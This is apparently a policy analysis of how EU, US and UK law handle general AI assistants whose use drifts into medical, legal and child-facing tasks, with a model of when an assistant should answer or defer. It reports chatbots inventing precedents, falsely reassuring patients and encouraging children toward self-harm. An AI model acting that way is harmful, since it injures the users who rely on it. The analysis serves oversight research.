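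Whether a legal tool is on the high-risk list depends on whom it is meant to help. The Commission says that the list excludes tools for the parties to a case and their lawyers, as well as chatbots on court websites that explain deadlines and required documents. A tool for judges is likely to be high-risk if it suggests precedents based on the facts of a case, but not if it only searches by keyword. The list can therefore include software that helps a judge assess a tenant's claim, but it excludes the tenant's own assistant, even if that assistant invents a case to support the claim.

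The Commission makes a similar distinction in education. A system that helps to decide a student's grade or educational path is high-risk, but a system for tutoring or feedback is not. Software that students choose to use is also not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised qualification. Most homework help is therefore excluded, even if a pupil relies on it every day and learns something false from it.

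#### Medical advice and talking toys

General medical advice can become high-risk through the Act's other route, which covers products that need an outside check under EU product law. The European Commission says these can include consumer products, remote services and add-ons to existing software.

EU medical device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside check. If a provider declared its assistant was for diagnosing patients, the assistant would therefore probably be both a medical device and a high-risk AI system.

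Paragraph 12 probably can't produce the same result when the provider doesn't mention medicine. The Commission presents it as a general principle for both routes, but also says that the AI Act does not extend product laws to new products. Device law would therefore still determine whether an assistant is a medical device, based on what its manufacturer intended. A provider that advertised its assistant for everything and never mentioned medicine might be treated as intending recruitment but not diagnosis. If so, paragraph 12 would have the least effect in health, where the evidence of undeclared use is strongest.

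The product route also covers some toys. An AI component can be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, and the Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. The Commission gives AI that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of a harmless feature. The AI in a talking toy that encouraged a child to self-harm, however, might meet the definition, and would be high-risk if the toy also needed an outside check. A general assistant on a tablet would not be high-risk through this route, even if it had the same conversation with the child.

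#### Side effects and changes to the list

An assistant could still be classed as high-risk because of recruitment, and that classification could then cover its other uses. Article 9's duties on foreseeable misuse and under-18s would apply, so a rule about hiring could lead a company to examine risks to children. The benefit would be limited because the tests must suit the system's intended purpose. The provider would therefore not necessarily have to meet a threshold for medical or legal answers.

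The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers. Legal advice to the public might fit under the administration of justice. Health advice and companionship for children don't clearly fit any of the areas, so adding them might require the European Parliament and member states to amend the Act.

### What counts as intent in US device law

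The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. Software can qualify, but in 2016 Congress excluded several kinds, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excluded some decision-support software for health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

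Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA looks for a company's "objective intent", meaning what its words and conduct show, whatever its managers privately had in mind. The evidence can come from labels, advertisements, statements by staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

A manufacturer's knowledge of an undeclared use can also be evidence of intended use. The FDA changed this part of the regulation in 2021. The old version ended by requiring a manufacturer that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it. Read literally, this meant a company could acquire a new intended use simply by learning what doctors did with its product.

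The FDA deleted that sentence and added that a company would not be regarded as intending a new use of a device solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use the device in that way. This limit applies to devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, and to those exempt from premarket notification.

The FDA's regulation treats a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labelled nor advertised as possible evidence of intent. There is a limit for devices already lawfully on the market: the FDA cannot infer intent solely from the maker's knowledge that health care providers use the device for such a purpose. But a general assistant has usually not been through device review, and most people who ask one about a rash are not professionals. Even where the limit applies, the FDA can consider the company's knowledge together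 with other evidence.

Under the 2021 amendment, a company's knowledge of a use is not enough on its own to establish intent if the device is authorised. OpenAI can't rely on this defence, but that doesn't mean knowledge alone is enough for other products. The FDA would still have to show that the company intended a medical use.

#### The January 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA made its guidance on wellness products and its guidance on clinical decision-support software more permissive. Like other FDA guidance, the revised documents are not binding, but unlike the discussion paper the agency issued in August, they set out its current policy.

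The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that companies intend only for general wellness. The FDA does not intend to check whether these products meet the requirements for devices. The revised version is more lenient toward wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, as long as the maker does not offer them for diagnosing or managing a disease. An assistant that suggests a bedtime routine could easily qualify as a wellness product, but telling a user that their chest pain can wait until Monday is a recommendation about a possible disease, and a mistake could be fatal.

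The decision-support guidance is about software for professionals. The FDA previously held that software offering only a single recommendation did not qualify for the exclusion. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help a company that sells an assistant to doctors. It does not help with advice to patients, because Congress limited the exclusion to recommendations to health professionals.

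### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

The argument that ChatGPT Health is a medical device begins with its design. OpenAI built it to comment on users' medical records and answer questions about symptoms, and named it "Health". The company also knows how many people ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and has publicised tests in which its models outperformed doctors. Together, these facts are much stronger evidence of an intended medical use than knowledge of that use alone.

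OpenAI's main answer is its statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The statement is evidence of the company's intent, but it can't settle the matter if the design and the rest of the marketing indicate that the product is meant for those uses. If a user uploads blood results and the product explains which disease they suggest and what to do next, it is performing a diagnostic task despite the disclaimer.

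OpenAI has better arguments than the disclaimer. Many uses of ChatGPT Health, such as preparing questions for an appointment, understanding an insurance policy or planning exercise, are probably not medical in the legal sense. US law requires the FDA to look at software functions separately, so a diagnostic function would not make these others into medical devices. Training a model to refer people to a doctor could show either that OpenAI expects to give medical advice or that it is trying not to.

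The answer therefore depends on the function:

| Function | Case for calling it a device |
|---|---|
| Explaining what a medical term means | Weak |
| Suggesting questions for an appointment | Weak |
| Summarising a user's records without interpreting them | Fairly weak |
| Saying what a user's results suggest about disease | Strong |
| Advising a user how urgently to seek care for symptoms | Strong |

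The 2021 amendment makes little difference to the last two rows, where the case rests on design and presentation as well as knowledge. It matters more for ordinary ChatGPT. If a company offered a plain text assistant with no health claims or health features, the FDA would have little to rely on except the company's knowledge of how people used it. The case would be much weaker, even if the assistant gave the same advice.

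Even a strong legal argument would not oblige the FDA to act. Its 2022 policy on software and mobile medical apps lists functions that may meet the definition of a device but that the agency does not intend to regulate. These include apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a health care provider. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT Health does something similar. But the maker of a fixed checklist can review its answers in advance, whereas ChatGPT Health can behave unpredictably, as its missing crisis banners showed. The FDA could reasonably decide that a policy written for simpler apps should not cover it.

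Neither a court nor the FDA appears to have formally ruled on the product. In January, OpenAI asked the FDA for a clearer route to market for consumer medical AI, which suggests that the company expects at least some such products to need one.

### What the rules encourage providers to do

A provider's easiest response is to change its wording. In the EU, it can remove recruitment from its advertisements and exclude it in its terms and technical documents. If it does this consistently, paragraph 12 may no longer apply, even if employers keep using the model for recruitment. The change would help a little, because some customers would read the exclusion and providers would stop encouraging the use, but it would not make the model's answers safer.

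Careful wording protects a company less in the US, because the FDA can also consider what a product is built to do. A company that deleted the word "diagnosis" from its website but kept a button for interpreting blood results would have removed only some of the evidence of intended use. Its position would be stronger if it removed the button, or if it offered the feature only to clinicians and met the conditions for decision-support software.

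Narrowing the product changes what users actually receive, which is both an advantage and a drawback. Refusing to rank job applicants would probably deprive few people of essential help, but refusing to discuss symptoms would be a much greater loss for people without a doctor. A provider could instead restrict specific tasks, for example by letting the assistant explain a blood test but not recommend a change of medication.

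Providers have the least incentive to accept the stricter tier, since it brings testing and paperwork that a competitor with better-drafted exclusions may avoid. Accepting it makes most sense for a company that wants to advertise the use. A hospital may pay more for an authorised triage product than for a general assistant whose terms forbid triage. In the US, the company could seek authorisation for that function and leave the rest of the assistant outside device law. In the EU, *abeldantas* suggests something similar, complying only for the high-risk parts, but the draft doesn't explain how a provider would separate those parts within a single chat window.

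The two approaches also affect whether companies want to know about drift. In the US, a provider that measures medical use and publishes the result creates evidence that it knew about that use. In the EU, private measurements do not change the intended purpose, but a public report celebrating medical use might count as a promotional statement. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company to measure or publish less. Regulators could help by promising not to treat monitoring data, on their own, as proof of intent. The FDA's 2021 amendment already gives makers of authorised devices a version of this protection when health care providers use their devices in undeclared ways. A similar protection for general assistants would make it safer for AI companies to measure how people use them.

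## Who must reassess a model whose use has drifted, and when?

Under the EU AI Act, a business that repurposes an assistant for a high-risk use can become its provider, and must then assess it for that use. But when millions of private users change what they ask an assistant, the Act gives nobody a clear duty to reassess it. The FDA holds the maker of the finished medical device responsible, but only if the product is legally a device. The UK's Online Safety Act is one of the few laws that treat a change in users as a reason to reassess.

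### A hospital repurposes an assistant

Suppose a hospital licenses a general assistant for drafting letters, and its emergency department later starts using it to rank patients by urgency. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's high-risk list. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the current official text, lists three ways a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The hospital has done the third, so it must now manage the system's risks, document it, and carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the high-risk requirements.

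The assistant's supplier stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but it still has to cooperate. The July 2026 amendment specified that the supplier must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether the supplier's own tests had shown that the assistant underestimates the severity of asthma attacks.

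The supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban also helps keep the assistant out of the high-risk tier. If the hospital ignored the ban, it would be legally responsible for a model it cannot inspect. It could test the answers, but it would get no help in finding out why some were wrong.

Another paragraph of Article 25 may give the hospital some leverage. It requires the supplier of a component in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access the supplier will give. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, notes that this paragraph has no opt-out for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. It is unclear which of the two rules prevails.

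In this example somebody decided to use the assistant for triage, but in practice the change might be gradual. A nurse might ask it to summarise some notes, then to compare two patients, and eventually to say who should go first. CERRE describes a similar progression among personnel staff, who use the assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, and considers it unclear whether their employer has changed the intended purpose. The Act's wording fits such cases badly, because the provider's documents define the intended purpose and the nurse does not change those documents.

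CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Its paper belongs to a series that Apple and Microsoft, among other companies, supported or gave input to. Both companies have an interest in where the threshold is set, but the concern is reasonable. A small clinic cannot carry out a conformity assessment every time someone tries a new prompt. A workable test might be whether the organisation knows that staff rely on the assistant for a listed decision and lets them continue. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

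The hospital's position also depends on how its supplier described the assistant. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems not already classified as high-risk. If the supplier advertised the assistant for all uses, and it was therefore high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft reading, the supplier was already the provider and the hospital is only a deployer.

### A start-up builds a legal app

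A start-up that develops a legal app on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the app's provider. Its assessment duties depend on whom the app is for. Helping tenants is not on the high-risk list, so the high-risk rules would not require a new assessment even if half the app's users moved from checking letters to drafting court claims.

An app that helps judges apply the law is high-risk, so a start-up that builds one needs a conformity assessment before selling it. The start-up also needs a written agreement with the developer of the model it uses. Article 25 exempts many free and open-source components from this second requirement, but not general-purpose models. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model may therefore need written terms from a developer it has never dealt with.

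If court staff began using the tenants' app to help judges assess claims, the court could become a provider in the same way as the hospital. It might not have to tell the app's original provider. CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act to notify that provider of a modification. It also notes that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do.

### What counts as a substantial modification?

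A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The compliance condition mostly concerns changes to the model or product. Use drift can meet the other condition, but only where it amounts to a new intended purpose.

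Suppose the start-up assessed its judicial app on rent disputes and courts now want to use it in child custody cases. A mistake in a custody case could do far more harm, yet both uses fall under the same entry on the list. CERRE thinks regulators can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial, but finds it unclear whether the same is true when a purpose broadens within a single entry. It gives the example of a hiring tool that a vendor assessed for entry-level shop jobs and a retailer then uses for every job it advertises.

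Replacing the model inside a high-risk product may also require a new assessment, depending partly on what the first one anticipated. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial, so they do not trigger a new assessment. This gives providers a reason to make the first assessment broad, which helps safety if they test the wider range but harms it if they only describe it. When a new assessment is needed, EU product guidance reduces the work by letting the manufacturer reuse earlier tests for anything the modification did not affect.

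CERRE gives a hypothetical case in which four AI systems work together in a hospital. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a ward alarm's sensitivity is set using that estimate. An update within the first system's approved plan makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm's maker validated the alarm on the old estimates, so it may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so it is unclear who should reassess the alarm.

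CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. This would work for high-risk systems, which have an initial assessment to compare with, but general-purpose assistants usually don't have one.

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A new group of users would not be a change in design.

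### Millions of private users ask medical questions

In the third case, people who used an assistant for recipes start asking it about chest pain. This change involves no contract, new product or decision by an organisation.

Private users are not deployers, but Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party", a phrase that contains no exemption for personal use. Even so, someone who asks an assistant about their own symptoms would almost certainly not become a provider. They have not changed the provider's description of the product, and their question does not make the assistant high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses does not cover it. It would also be unreasonable to expect a conformity assessment from each of 200 million people.

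The assistant's provider is a more sensible candidate to reassess it. But Article 25 transfers duties when somebody else changes a system's purpose, and nobody has done that here. The provider keeps its existing duties, and if the assistant was never high-risk, these do not include testing it against a medical threshold. The provider could declare a medical purpose, but it has little reason to.

National authorities can investigate an AI system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and can challenge a provider that wrongly treated a listed system as low-risk. These powers let authorities intervene in particular cases, but do not require anyone to retest an assistant when its users change.

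The best argument that somebody has a duty to reassess comes from the Act's separate rules on models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks from how people use the models. The Act's definition of these risks mentions foreseeable harm to public health. A provider that learned its model was telling large numbers of people to stay at home during an emergency would struggle to argue that this was irrelevant.

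A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so ordinary medical mistakes may not qualify. Article 55 also sets no limit on medical errors. This leaves a general duty that a regulator could extend to medical use, and it applies only to providers of the largest models.

### The FDA's grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper is a request for early comments, not guidance or a change of policy, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October.

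The FDA proposes to place each function on a grid. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), one axis has four levels of activity: informing the user without directing them, directing the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats some of the FDA's examples.

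| What the function does | Less severe if wrong | More severe if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a model's advice can direct a user even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a mistake.

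This approach could cover drift within a single conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that an exchange can begin with general information and become more directive as it continues. A user might first ask what a blood test measures and ten messages later ask whether they can skip the emergency department. According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposed tests would check whether a device stays within its scope over several messages and would count excessive refusals as failures.

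#### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate the finished product as its maker intends to sell it, so a start-up that built a diagnostic tool could not rely on the model developer's own tests. Innolitics mentions UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol. That design leaves less room for drift than a general assistant does, because the protocol stays the same when the conversation changes subject.

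A device maker may know little about the model it has bought. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, such as the origin of the training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. Hall Render stresses that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe.

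The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. The EU requires suppliers to cooperate unless they forbid high-risk uses, whereas the FDA's scheme would be voluntary. In both places, a developer that does not want to support medical products can largely avoid doing so.

#### Less certainty before launch, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device in return for stronger monitoring later. The maker might repeat its tests regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA applications and whose clients would save money before launch, strongly supports this trade-off. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of a model and one group of patients, while later monitoring can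 reveal failures that nobody predicted.

Some failures, however, are easy to find before launch. If a test of 3,000 representative cases produces no serious errors, the maker can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The assistant in the opening example made serious errors in 0.4% of medical conversations, so the same test would have turned up about 12. With 100,000 medical conversations a week, four weeks of monitoring would have found the problem only after about 1,600 serious errors. OpenAI has had doctors review 3,500 responses for a comparison, so a test of this size is realistic for a large provider.

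Monitoring is more valuable for what a provider could not have tested, such as how the model handles a new group of users who describe symptoms differently. There is therefore a good case for replacing some testing with monitoring when the uncertainty is about future use, but a weak one when a few thousand test cases would reveal the errors.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. The agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to accept them in practice, and the monitoring proposals may require new powers. Formal policy could also take years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the key guidance years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

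The larger problem for private users of a general assistant is that the grid applies only to medical devices. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain which functions of generative AI software are devices. Someone could use the grid to rate the risk of ordinary ChatGPT's advice on chest pain without OpenAI having any duty to reassess the chatbot.

### When should a re-assessment begin?

A re-assessment can happen on a fixed timetable or after a model change, an incident or a measured change in use. Existing laws contain examples of all four.

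| Trigger | Example in law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools | Use can change soon after a test |
| Model change | The EU's rule on substantial modifications | Use can drift while the model stays the same |
| Incident | The EU's rules on serious incidents | Someone has to be harmed first |
| Change in users | The UK's children's access assessments | The provider has to measure its users |

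#### A fixed interval

A yearly test is easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check the date, but it may come long after a model's use has changed. In the opening example, drift added 2,000 serious medical errors a week. If the whole change happened at once, at a random point in the year, a yearly re-assessment would begin 26 weeks later on average, after 52,000 additional errors. If an alarm triggered the re-assessment after six weeks, it would begin after 12,000.

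Reassessing at fixed intervals can still find problems that were there from the start, which triggers that depend on change would miss. In the same example, waiting for something to change would have left the original 400 errors a week in place. A first assessment of all widespread high-stakes uses, repeated regularly, would have caught them.

#### A model change

An audit can also go out of date because the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups. The business pitches were identical, but the founders differed in name and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total.

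OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name after a year, but its pattern of bias had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The evidence is stronger for the overall change than for the individual changes, none of which passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini could not determine the cause. Of the other three models in the original test, two had been retired and one was no longer available in the same way.

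Repeating the old measurement can also mislead. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those who were funded about €30,400 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,400. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. A medical re-assessment that repeated only the old test questions could go wrong in the same way.

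Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring generally available models. In the two cases where the promise could be checked, the provider had promised six months and gave three. Google also redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026 while the old name kept working. Facchini recommends that providers announce changes and identify the model version in every response, and that changes trigger new audits.

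A study of smaller models supports testing again at each release. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of four open-weight model families on questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. One family's truthfulness score fell from 51% to 25%. The models were much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, whose scores may change by different amounts. Fan and colleagues say their results do not support any particular number of months between tests.

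A rule that waits for a new version will still do nothing if a hospital's staff begin using an unchanged assistant for triage.

#### An incident

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 days if someone has died. Providers must also investigate the incident and assess the risk. Serious incidents are a sensible trigger for reassessing rare uses that usage statistics would miss, since a single well-documented case can reveal a failure that affects many people.

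The duty does not cover assistants outside the high-risk tier. Even where it applies, if a patient dies at home after an assistant falsely reassured them, the family may never see the conversation.

#### A measured change in users

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to making use drift a trigger for reassessment. It requires online services within its scope to assess whether children are likely to use them. A service that concludes they are not must repeat the assessment at least once a year. It must also do so before making a significant change that is relevant to the assessment, or when evidence shows that its age checks have become less effective or that the number of children using it has increased significantly.

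If children are likely to use the service, its provider must assess the risks to them and meet the Act's stricter child-safety duties. A change in who uses the service can therefore trigger these duties even if the provider never advertised to children and the product hasn't changed.

The Act has weaknesses as a template for rules on assistants. It gives no figure for a "significant" increase. A provider that avoids measuring its users will also have less evidence of one, although it still has to check in its yearly assessment. The duty also depends on the type of service. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, said in November 2024 that chatbots can fall under the Act if they let users share content with each other or search several websites. A simple companion chatbot that does neither may not have to carry out these assessments.

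A rule for medical use could require a new assessment every year, after a significant model change, after a serious incident, or when the number of people asking about symptoms rises substantially. It should track the number of people as well as the medical share of use, since the number exposed to medical errors can double while the share stays the same.

### Liability after the harm

Liability can give a provider a reason to reassess an assistant even when no regulator requires it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

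Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Under the AI Act, a provider that excludes medical advice in all its documents may keep that use outside the intended purpose, but in a liability claim an injured user could cite published usage statistics to show that the use was foreseeable. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates while it controls the product. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as a manufacturer.

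It is less clear whether a wrong answer makes an assistant defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the Court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new Directive, information still does not count as a product. An injured user could argue that an assistant is different because software generates the advice, and courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument.

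The Directive also does not cover purely financial losses. A tenant who lost a case after relying on an invented precedent would need another legal basis for a claim. Liability under the Directive is therefore a stronger incentive to test medical and child-facing use than legal use.

In the United States, the best-known lawsuits concern children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and accepted that the app could be treated as a product in claims about its design. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several other families' cases, so the claims never reached a jury.

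The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint describes a clear drift in his use of ChatGPT, from schoolwork to long discussions of suicide before his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing among other things that he had misused the product and that some of his use was unintended or unforeseeable.

That argument becomes harder to make as providers learn more about their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came after Adam's death, so it does not show what OpenAI knew when he died, but it would be relevant to later cases.

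Bad legal advice from an AI assistant can harm people who never used it, as well as those who did. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer sought compensation for the cost of responding to her filings.

Causation is a particular problem in medical claims because a patient would have to show what they would have done without the assistant, and the transcript may show that they left out an important symptom. Lawsuits also reach court too long after the harm to trigger a reassessment, though they can punish a failure to reassess and perhaps encourage other companies to do better.

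### Who can see the drift, and who can fix it?

Legal economists often argue that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost. When a model's use drifts, that is someone who can notice the change and act on it.

| | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Most use of its own consumer product, but less of its customers' apps | The model, the product and its limits |
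| Deployer | How its own staff or customers use the system | Whether and how they use it, but usually not the model |
| Regulator | Published data, complaints and whatever it can demand | The rules, and whether a product stays on the market |
| Professional user | Individual answers and their context | Whether to rely on an answer |

When private users drift into higher-stakes uses, the provider is best placed to reassess the model. It can measure a rise in medical questions, test the model on them and change the answers for everyone. No hospital or start-up is involved, and users can see only their own conversations. Limiting the duty to high-stakes uses that reach a certain number of people would answer the main objection, which is that one company cannot test every possible use. A provider with a billion users can afford a medical test that would be excessive for an app with a thousand.

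In the hospital's case, there is a stronger argument for making the deployer reassess the model. The hospital's managers know that the emergency department is using the assistant for triage, and they can stop it the same day. The supplier may see only medical text from a business account. But a deployer should not have to discover by trial and error the failures that the supplier already knows about, so a duty on the hospital makes sense only if the supplier has to share what it knows. This is an argument against the opt-out in Article 25, at least when the supplier learns about the use and continues to sell the service.

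The start-up can see what its customers ask and can change the app's instructions, sources and filters, but the model's developer controls updates to the model. Facchini proposes a similar division, in which the provider is responsible for the model and its name, and the organisation using the model is responsible for its own reliance on a dated audit.

Professional users notice errors that nobody else can. A doctor may realise that an assistant's summary left out an allergy, or a lawyer that a citation does not exist. They should check the answers they rely on, as the English courts expect of solicitors. But they should not be responsible for re-assessing the model, because a doctor who sees one omission cannot tell whether it happens once in ten summaries or once in ten thousand. A duty to report such errors would make use of what they notice without requiring them to estimate error rates.

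A regulator knows less than providers and deployers about how a model is used, but it has no product to sell. Providers and deployers can both lose money if they discover that an assistant belongs in a stricter tier, so neither should decide alone how large a change in use requires reassessment. The regulator can set that threshold in advance, demand the usage figures and check a sample of the test results. It would make little sense for the regulator to run every test, because it would first need to obtain conversations and expertise that providers already have.

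Most of this does not apply to open-weight models, because their developers cannot see how people use them or change copies that people have already downloaded. No trigger for reassessment after release can work for those copies, so the developer's only good opportunity to test the model for medical use is before release.

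## Can a model adjust its own caution to the stakes it infers?

On the evidence so far, a model can only partly adjust its caution to the stakes it infers. Software can recognise many high-stakes conversations, but most models tested do not reliably answer more selectively when a mistake would have worse consequences. A simple rule applied outside the model works better, as long as the confidence figures it uses are accurate for the questions people actually ask.

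An assistant would infer the stakes by estimating, from the conversation and perhaps from the user's account, how much harm a wrong answer could do. If the stakes were high and the assistant was unsure, it would defer by asking a question, referring the user to a person or passing the case to another model. This approach is attractive because it does not depend on anyone declaring what the assistant is being used for.

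### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer brings a benefit *b*, a wrong answer has a cost *c*, and deferral has a cost *d*. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, then on average:

*value of answering = p × b − (1 − p) × c*

*value of deferring = −d*

Answering is better when p × (b + c) − c is greater than −d, which gives the rule:

*answer if p > (c − d) ÷ (b + c)*

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) credits a version of this rule to Chow in 1970. In the table, a right answer has a benefit of 1 and the costs are invented.

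| Situation | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of deferral | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| High stakes, with a doctor at hand | 99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10% chance of high stakes | 10.8 on average | 0 | 0.92 |
| High stakes, with nobody else to ask | 99 | 50 | 0.49 |

The third row matters most for a general assistant, which often cannot tell whether a headache comes from a hangover or a brain bleed. If an error has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 99 and a 90% chance of causing a harm of 1, the average harm is 10.8, and the bar is 10.8 ÷ 11.8, or about 0.92. This 10% chance of high stakes therefore raises the bar about 85% of the way from its low-stakes level to its high-stakes level.

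In the last row, deferring is itself dangerous, because the user has no doctor or the delay could be fatal. More caution is therefore not always safer, and the bar drops to 0.49, slightly below the low-stakes bar.

The bar also depends on which answer the assistant is considering. Wrongly telling someone with chest pain to stay at home could carry a penalty of 99, while wrongly telling them to call an ambulance might carry a penalty of only 1. If the penalty for deferring is 50, the bar for the ambulance advice is negative by the formula, so the assistant should give that advice even when a heart attack is unlikely. It might not do so if it treated every medical answer as equally risky.

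The same arithmetic determines when a clarifying question is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant is 95% likely to be right, there is a 10% chance of high stakes, and deferring neither gains nor loses anything. The assistant's chance of being right is above the 0.92 threshold for answering, and answering gains 0.41 on average. If a question revealed the stakes, the assistant could answer the low-stakes users, gaining 0.90 each time, and defer for the rest. The average gain would then be 0.81, so the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.40.

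### Inferring the stakes

#### Reading the model's activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples, and the probes used activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. In tests on six other collections of text, including medical and mental health material, the probes scored a random high-stakes conversation higher than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average.

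False alarms are as much of a problem here as for topic classifiers. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%, but such models needed up to a million times as much computing. If 3% of a million conversations were high-stakes (an invented share), the probe would catch 12,900 of them, miss 17,100 and raise 9,700 false alarms.

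A provider can catch many more high-stakes conversations by accepting more false alarms, which is reasonable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second, more careful check. McKenzie and colleagues found that passing the probe's least certain cases to a language model often matched the accuracy of using the language model on every case, with a third to a half of the computation.

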